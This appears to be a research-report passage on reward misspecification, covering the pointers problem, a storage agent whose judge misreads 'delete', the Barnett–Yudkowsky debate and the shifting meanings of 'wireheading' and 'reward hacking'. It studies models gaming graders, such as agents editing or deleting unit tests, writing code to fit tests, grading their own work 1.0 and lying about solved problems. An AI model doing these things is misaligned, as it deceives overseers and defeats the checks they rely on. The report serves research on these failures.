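Even if the grader reads well and the policy reports honestly, the word may have no settled meaning in the new case. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth traces this to the fact that people care about things they infer but never directly observe, such as whether a stranger is happy. These things are latent variables in a person's model of the world. People want the stranger to actually be happy, and merely believing it would not satisfy them. So an AI has to find out what, if anything, such a variable refers to in the real world.

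Sometimes a word in the stated reward refers to nothing. A person who values the happiness of ghosts wants actual ghosts to be happy, but an AI with a better model of the world finds no ghosts to help. The AI then faces a dilemma that Wentworth describes. If it plans with the person's model, its predictions may be wrong, but its own model may not define the variables that the person's values depend on.

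The dilemma is mild for many words. Wentworth notes that "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and that even an alien with a very different model would find the pattern useful for prediction. A judge that has learned English has presumably learned most such patterns. The dilemma is harder when the pattern no longer holds, as in Wei Dai's examples of copied and merged minds. The everyday human model contains a self, other people and inanimate matter, and it is unclear how someone with a very large number of copies, or a group mind with no boundaries between its members, should act on it. The rubric "respect the user's wishes" would be equally unclear if the user had been copied and the copies disagreed.

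One reply to Wentworth suggests that an AI should learn how people would want to handle such discoveries. People have often found that something they valued didn't exist, and they revise their concepts in ways they can later endorse or regret. Unlike the structural matching in the corridor example, this approach uses information about what people want. But it assumes that people's standards for revising concepts settle how to handle these discoveries, and Wei Dai thinks there may be no principled translation.

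*Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a related puzzle. Suppose a procedure could learn to extend human concepts safely from a limited set of answers to factual questions. If extending them correctly depends on human values, the procedure must have gotten information about those values from somewhere, yet its designers deliberately left that information out of the data. One answer in the discussion is that it came from assuming that each concept has a true boundary to find. That assumption is false for a word whose users have never drawn a boundary in the relevant place.

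### One line of a rubric

The rubric for an agent that manages storage might include the line "do not delete the user's data." Suppose the system keeps data in blocks, and each file name is a reference to some blocks. Every Sunday, a cleaning program erases any block without a reference. On Wednesday, a user asks the agent to free some space, and it removes the last reference to a folder of photographs. The agent never runs a command that erases data, and every block is still intact that evening, but the cleaning program erases the photographs on Sunday.

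Lawyers distinguish textualism, which goes by the ordinary meaning of a rule's words, from purposivism, which goes by what the rule is for. A textualist could argue that the agent didn't delete the files because it didn't erase anything, or that it did because people say they have "deleted" a file when they have only removed its name. The user's purpose settles the case easily, because someone who wants to look at the photographs next month can't.

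One simple rule would have the judge treat every removed reference as a deletion. The table compares this rule with a narrow reading of the text as a ban on erasing data, and with the purpose of keeping the photographs available.

| What the agent does | Narrow text | Judge's rule | User's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erases the only copy | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Removes the last reference | No violation | Violation | Violation |
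| Removes one of two references | No violation | Violation | No violation |
| Destroys the only key to encrypted photographs | No violation | No violation | Violation |

The judge's rule corrects the narrow reading in the second row, raises a false alarm in the third and misses the loss in the fourth. A capable judge would not follow such a crude rule, and could probably get all four rows right if it knew how the system worked. But it would do so by reasoning about the user's purpose and Sunday's cleaning, which the rubric doesn't mention.

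If the judge is inconsistent, training gives the model an incentive to exploit the inconsistency. Suppose that moving the photographs to an archive scores 0.7. Removing the references frees more space and scores 1, unless the judge calls it a deletion and scores it 0. If that happens a quarter of the time, removing the references averages 0.75, so training favours it.

The second difficulty arises when the judge relies on the agent's account. The agent may plan in terms of blocks and reference counts and have no variable that corresponds to "deleted". If asked whether any data has been deleted, a direct translator would answer that the photographs can't be recovered after Sunday. A human simulator would answer "no" if a typical person who saw the intact blocks and the successful clean-up would think nothing had been deleted.

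The developers could amend the line to forbid anything that makes the user's data unrecoverable later. This covers the lost key and the missing reference, but the judge would then have to predict what the storage system will do. For this example, a better grader would wait until Monday and try to open the photographs, so it would not need to interpret "delete".

No such test helps if the system has compressed the photographs into a model and the agent then erases the originals. The model can redraw each photograph so well that the user can't tell the difference, although few of the pixels are the same. The user may care about how the pictures look or about having the record the camera made, and may never have had a reason to distinguish the two. The text doesn't decide the case, and neither does the user's purpose until the user forms a view. The agent could avoid the loss by asking the user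 before erasing anything, but only if it recognizes that there is something to ask about.

### Does understanding values solve the old problem?

A LessWrong post by Barnett (2023), *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, started a long dispute about what models such as GPT-4 implied for earlier warnings. Barnett addressed Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He accepted that they had never thought an advanced AI would fail to understand human values, but claimed that they had expected it to be hard to produce an explicit function that people could use to tell good outcomes from bad ones.

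One of Barnett's examples was a talk in which Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse and the enchanted broom. Mickey tells the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room because the instruction leaves out everything else he cares about. Barnett argued that GPT-4 generally does what people mean, and that it can judge whether an outcome is good nearly as reliably as an average person. People can use these judgments, unlike values hidden inside a model. He argued that developers could soon treat such a model as an adequate "human value function", but stressed that this would not make any AI care about maximizing it.

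Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He distinguished what an AI can predict from what it prefers. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because the AI's preferences would have to include all that detail, and an AI could know the detail without preferring what humans value.

Another participant restated Barnett's position that the details of what is good no longer have to be specified piece by piece, because a short instruction to ask GPT what is good now points to all of them. Someone on MIRI's side replied that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks that solves alignment. Others objected that the comparison was unfair because a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could share the agent's knowledge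 and follow its reasoning. One commenter noted that a reward model built from a pretrained language model already contains the knowledge.

Barnett was largely right about the grader. Developers now use language models to supply the reward, so they no longer have to write a utility function by hand. But his standard was the judgment of an average person, and an optimizer searching for high-scoring outputs will find cases where that judgment fails. The storage agent needs a judge that evaluates unusual deletions correctly, since the difficulty was not with ordinary ones.

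A policy can understand a value without being motivated by it. Training with a grader that understands "delete" makes some outputs more likely, but the policy might learn to protect data, to avoid whatever the grader calls a deletion, or to follow a habit that happened to score well. Khursheed and colleagues trained models on a constitution, and the models understood its rules well enough to argue that the rules didn't apply, and cheated once training rewarded cheating.

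Some participants thought Yudkowsky drew the line too sharply. One asked what evidence could show that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them, given that training reliably changes how it behaves. Another granted that current models do care about people's preferences in some sense, but said the real issue was whether they would keep caring in new situations and under much stronger optimization. A third proposed using a language model's own concepts to define an agent's goals, at least as a first approximation, and thought the neglected question was how well those concepts would hold up as the agent kept learning.

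## How the words wireheading and reward tampering changed meaning

Researchers now apply their terms for reward failures to more cases than they used to. "Wireheading" originally meant direct stimulation of the brain, and now sometimes means a model giving its own work an inflated grade. "Reward hacking" described agents in training, but people now also use it for deployed chatbots and coding agents, where usually nothing computes a reward. An argument that holds for one meaning of a term may not hold for another.

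### From rats to machines

James Olds and Peter Milner reported their experiments with rats and electrodes in 1954. Sixty years later, Yampolskiy wrote in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* that the rats would cross an electrified grid to reach the lever that stimulated their brains, and that they lost interest in food and water and died early. According to The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021), no rats died in the original experiments, and evidence that such stimulation could be deadly came later. The familiar story seems to combine several studies.

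Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, traces the word "wirehead" to fiction. Larry Niven's story "Death by Ecstasy" and Spider Robinson's novel *Mindkiller* (1982) both deal with people who wire their pleasure centres. Yudkowsky's glossary gives the word several meanings for AI. A "wirehead AI" has replaced its goal with the indicator that it has achieved the goal. The "wirehead problem" also includes cases where part of a mind cheats by marking itself as desirable. The "wirehead fallacy" is the belief that any sufficiently intelligent being must value pleasure above everything.

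Yampolskiy's example of cheating is Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that invented rules for making discoveries and rated how useful they were. One rule reached nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found a valuable conjecture. Yampolskiy also describes an episode in which Eurisko changed its standards so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, then did nothing for the rest of the night. He calls both episodes wireheading. In this report's terms, the first is input tampering, because the rule falsified a record that its rating depended on, and the second is reward function tampering.

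Seven years before Omohundro's paper on AI drives, Yudkowsky argued that an AI would use its present goals to judge a wireheaded future and would reject it. He also argued that replacing a goal with its indicator has no natural stopping point. If a counter of successes could replace success as the goal, then the AI's belief about the counter could replace the counter, and so on. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the replacement follows from what a goal is, but it doesn't show that a particular system couldn't stop at the counter.

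Yudkowsky used "wireheading" mainly to describe what an AI values, while other writers used it for what an agent does. Tomasik (2014) uses "wirehead" for organisms that fake their reward signals, and he includes agents whose goals concern the outside world. Africa and Ting define wireheading as manipulation of the apparatus that measures reward, citing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

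Yampolskiy uses "wireheading" most broadly, to mean triggering a reward directly instead of doing what the reward is for. His usage includes counterfeiting money, cheating in exams and paying for good reviews. He calls the delusion box "indirect wireheading". An agent can also wirehead others, as in a scenario from *What is wireheading* where a machine with the goal of making humans happy wireheads the humans instead of itself.

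### The split between gaming and tampering

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, made "reward hacking" a standard term. The paper used it both for agents that exploit a bug to inflate a game score and for agents that interfere with the calculation of their reward. This left open which cases of reward hacking counted as wireheading.

In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong (2019) considers an AI that is rewarded for raising air pressure. The AI is clearly wireheading if it rewrites its reward counter, threatens the people who set the reward, or builds small pressurized domes around the world's barometers. If it fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, it has failed its designers, but it has raised the pressure of the whole atmosphere, not just the barometer readings.

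Under Armstrong's definition, an agent wireheads if, instead of pursuing the intended goal, it manipulates a narrow channel that people use to measure the goal, and this stops the channel from measuring the goal. "Narrow" is a matter of degree. If the domes grew until they merged into one around the planet, the AI would pass from wireheading to something else, with unclear cases in between.

Elsewhere, Armstrong also argues that wireheading is not a natural category and can only be defined relative to a desired goal. If the designers only wanted their AI to beat another AI's score and didn't care how, seizing control of the score would be a correct way to pursue that goal.

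Tom Everitt, who had used "wireheading" in the title of a 2016 paper with Hutter, commented on Armstrong's post that he had moved away from the word. He now used "reward hacking" for all cases where the reward the agent observes differs from its true performance. He divided these into reward gaming and reward tampering, the distinction used here. Tampering could affect the reward function, the observations or the preferences of a user who gives feedback. Everitt thought readers could understand a phrase such as "reward function tampering" without looking up a definition. He translated Armstrong's "wireheading" as tampering with the measurement of a goal.

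Everitt's terms did not drive out the old word. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a later LessWrong post, separates four things that people call wireheading:

- Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high reward in a way that its designers did not intend.
- Input tampering, in which the agent makes the reward function see what it would see in a good state of the world.
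- Reward function tampering, in which the agent changes the function.
- Wireheading proper, in which the agent alters the reward signal on its way to the learning algorithm.

Suppose the test script for the pump program writes a score to a file, and the training algorithm reads that file. An agent that writes 1 in the score file, instead of editing the log or the script, wireheads in the post's narrow sense. Everitt's comment has no separate name for this case, although overwriting the score interferes with the process that produces the reward.

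A commenter on the post would group all the kinds except specification gaming, because making the agent judge plans by its current values fixes each of them. Another replied that an agent's current values could already favour controlling its reward, as with the controller that lifted its float sensor.

### "Reward hacking" where nothing gives a reward

In a well-known early case of reward hacking, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles hitting targets instead of finishing the race. The score it collected was its training reward. METR notes that this agent had no idea how people meant the game to work. Modern language models often do know what their users want, and many of the best-known examples of their reward hacking come from tests or ordinary use rather than training.

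METR's 2025 post on o3 uses "reward hacking", as is common, for any way that a model cheats on a task, although according to a footnote its evaluations give no reward. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* objects that METR's results don't fully establish that o3 learned to cheat for reward in training. Training might instead have rewarded only honest successes and made the model so persistent that it cheated when it couldn't succeed honestly.

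Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a similar complaint in 2025 in *steve2152's Shortform*, his thread of short posts. He defined reward hacking as getting a high reinforcement-learning reward through a strategy that the reward's designers did not want. When o3 lies to a customer, there is normally no such reward to get. Byrnes accepted that o3 might have learned to lie because lying earned reward in training, but he thought that training in which no cheating succeeded might also have produced a ruthless focus on results.

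Zach Stein-Perlman answered that Anthropic had reported the first explanation for one of its own models. It said Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of writing code to fit particular tests came from reward hacking during training. This made Byrnes more sympathetic to the claim that reward hacking had caused o3's behavior. He still thought it wrong for a customer to say that o3 "reward-hacked" by editing unit tests.

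Rauno Arike, another participant, suggested keeping "reward hacking" for training and using "specification gaming" wherever a model satisfies the letter of an objective but not its purpose, whether the objective is a reward or a written request. Byrnes replied that "specification gaming" is also wrong if a customer asks o3 to debug some code and not to cheat, and o3 deletes the unit tests, because o3 has done the opposite of what the request specified. Arike agreed that deleting tests after a plain request to debug is a failure to follow instructions. If the customer had asked o3 to get all the tests to pass, Arike would have called the deletion specification gaming.

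There is also a case for the broad usage. Kei, a participant in the same discussion, thought it useful to have one term for such behavior whether or not it happens in training. Suppose an agent gets a high score in a test environment by cheating. Under Byrnes's definition, nobody can call this reward hacking until they know whether a training algorithm used the score, even though the agent did the same thing either way. This is awkward for people who study behavior, but less so for people who want to know what caused it, because they need to know about the training anyway.

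*Confusion around the term reward hacking* uses two separate terms, misspecified-reward exploitation and task gaming. Misspecified-reward exploitation is a relation between a model, the reward it trained on and the reward its developers wanted, so nobody can diagnose it from behavior alone. Task gaming is cheating on a task given in the model's prompt. A model that learns in training to edit tests does both, but one that learns to flatter people because a reward model overrates flattery only exploits the reward. Conversely, the post reports that models have learned task gaming from documents about reward hacking and from training in which every outcome was labeled correctly.

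### Four cases

The table applies each definition to four cases, most of which the writers did not discuss. In the first, a frozen reward model gives a high score to a persuasive but wrong summary. In the second, a coding agent in training edits a test file, and the edited tests determine its reward. In the third, a model writes a bad summary, grades it 1.0, and receives that grade as its reward, as in Africa and Ting's experiment. In the fourth, a customer asks an agent to debug a program, and the agent deletes the failing tests, but nothing computes a score.

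| Vocabulary | Persuasive, wrong summary | Edited test file | Self-grade of 1.0 | Deleted tests, no score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong | Probably not wireheading | Wireheading | Wireheading | Wireheading |
| Everitt | Reward gaming | Reward function tampering | Input tampering | No category |
| *Clarifying wireheading terminology* | Specification gaming | Reward function tampering | Wireheading | No category |
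| Africa and Ting | Reward hacking, but not wireheading | Wireheading | Wireheading | No category |
| Byrnes | Reward hacking | Reward hacking | Reward hacking | Not reward hacking |
| *Confusion around the term reward hacking* | Misspecified-reward exploitation | Misspecified-reward exploitation and task gaming | Misspecified-reward exploitation, perhaps also task gaming | Task gaming |
| METR | Unclear | Reward hacking | Reward hacking | Reward hacking |

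The persuasive summary is hard to place under definitions that mention manipulation or cheating. Armstrong says that teaching to the test usually isn't wireheading, because teachers drill students anyway. Persuasion is likewise a normal part of writing. Under METR's usage, the answer depends on whether the model cheated or made an honest mistake. METR similarly left one of its tasks out of its count because it couldn't tell whether models that used forbidden operations were trying to score higher or had forgotten the rule.

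A related disagreement is about whose wishes determine whether flattery is reward hacking. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* treats flattery as an exploited reward if the developers wanted less of it. Byrnes says that flattery learned from user ratings isn't reward hacking unless the average user dislikes it, and he guesses that the average user likes quite a lot of it.

All the definitions cover editing the test file and differ only in what they call it. Africa and Ting count any interference with how a reward is computed or observed as "wireheading", while *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves the word for changes to the reward signal itself.

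Everitt's category for the self-grade differs from the one in *Clarifying wireheading terminology* because the reward function, which normally turns an input into a reward, here returns the grade unchanged. The grade is both the input and the reward signal, so input tampering and wireheading proper are the same act. Yudkowsky's term "wirehead AI" would apply only if the AI valued the grade in place of a good summary, and we can't tell that from the grade alone.

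Most of the definitions mention reward, so they don't apply when nothing computes a score. Armstrong's definition still applies because it requires only a goal and a way of measuring it. The customer wanted a working program, the tests measured whether it worked, and the agent destroyed that measurement.

### What turns on the words

A commenter on Armstrong's post asked why anyone should separate wireheading from other reward hacking, since the remedy is always a reward that matches the real goal. Someone replied that different failures may need different remedies. Africa and Ting separate the two for the same reason. In this report's terms, gaming needs a better scoring rule, and tampering needs a grader the agent can't reach.

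The persuasive summary and the edited test file support this view. Moving the reward model to a protected machine would not lower the summary's score, because the model being trained never altered the reward model. Better test cases would not help if the agent could still delete them.

A single figure for reward hacking can lead developers to the wrong remedy. Suppose a pump agent earns an undeserved pass in 12 of 100 runs, 9 times by writing the expected answers into the program and 3 times by editing the test log. Running the tests on a protected machine would prevent the 3 log edits, but the other 9 programs would still pass. Developers who knew only the 12 percent rate might expect the protected machine to solve most of the problem.

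In the case of the deleted tests, there is no scoring rule to improve and no grader to separate from the agent. The developers instead need to find out what the model learned in training and why. One hypothesis is that training rewarded successful cheating. Byrnes points out that this implies the model would not cheat now if it had never had a chance to cheat successfully. Developers could test this by closing the loopholes in their training environments and training again. If the new model cheats less with customers, the loopholes were part of the cause. If it cheats as much as before, another explanation, such as excessive persistence, becomes more likely.

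Training can also encourage false claims even when there is no loophole to exploit. A reply to Byrnes suggests that models may lie about having solved a problem because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a right answer earns 1 and a guess is right 5 percent of the time, guessing is worth 0.05 on average, so training favours guessing over admitting ignorance even though the grader marks every answer correctly. If a wrong answer earned −0.1 instead, guessing would be worth 0.05 − 0.095 = −0.045, and training would favour the admission. Protecting the grader from tampering would not change either calculation.

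*Confusion around the term reward hacking* also suggests making models more willing to admit defeat when a task is too hard. That could help with cheating that comes from persistence, but it would not fix a faulty reward.

### When a word changes meaning within an argument

An argument can look valid because the same word appears in its premises and its conclusion, although the word has changed meaning in between. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* gives a real example, a paper from the research group Palisade Research on language models that cheat at chess. The paper explains specification gaming with examples of agents that exploited their training rewards. It then tests finished models, finds that they cheat to beat a chess engine, and calls this specification gaming too. A reader could easily reason as follows:

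1. Specification gaming is the exploitation of a flawed training reward.
2. These models engage in specification gaming.
3. These models therefore exploited a flawed training reward.

The first statement is about training and the second is about cheating at a task in a prompt, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The paper neither trained the models nor examined how their developers had trained them. Its authors did not draw this conclusion, and Arike notes that they explicitly claimed to have shown specification gaming, not reward hacking. The conclusion might still be true, but supporting it requires evidence about training, such as Anthropic's account of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

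The word "wireheading" can lead to a similar mistake about motives. Africa and Ting showed that models wirehead in the sense of inflating the grades that set their reward. In Yudkowsky's sense, a wirehead AI has made the indicator its goal. Someone who combined the two senses would conclude that an eight-billion-parameter model had come to value high grades for their own sake, which the experiment did not test. Turner objects to the same kind of inference when people cite reward hacking as proof that models want reward.

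The change of meaning can also make a system look safer than it is. Yudkowsky's argument that an advanced AI would not choose to wirehead covers only changes that the AI chooses, and a model in training doesn't choose its updates. A developer who overlooks this might take the argument as a reason to let a capable model grade itself in training.
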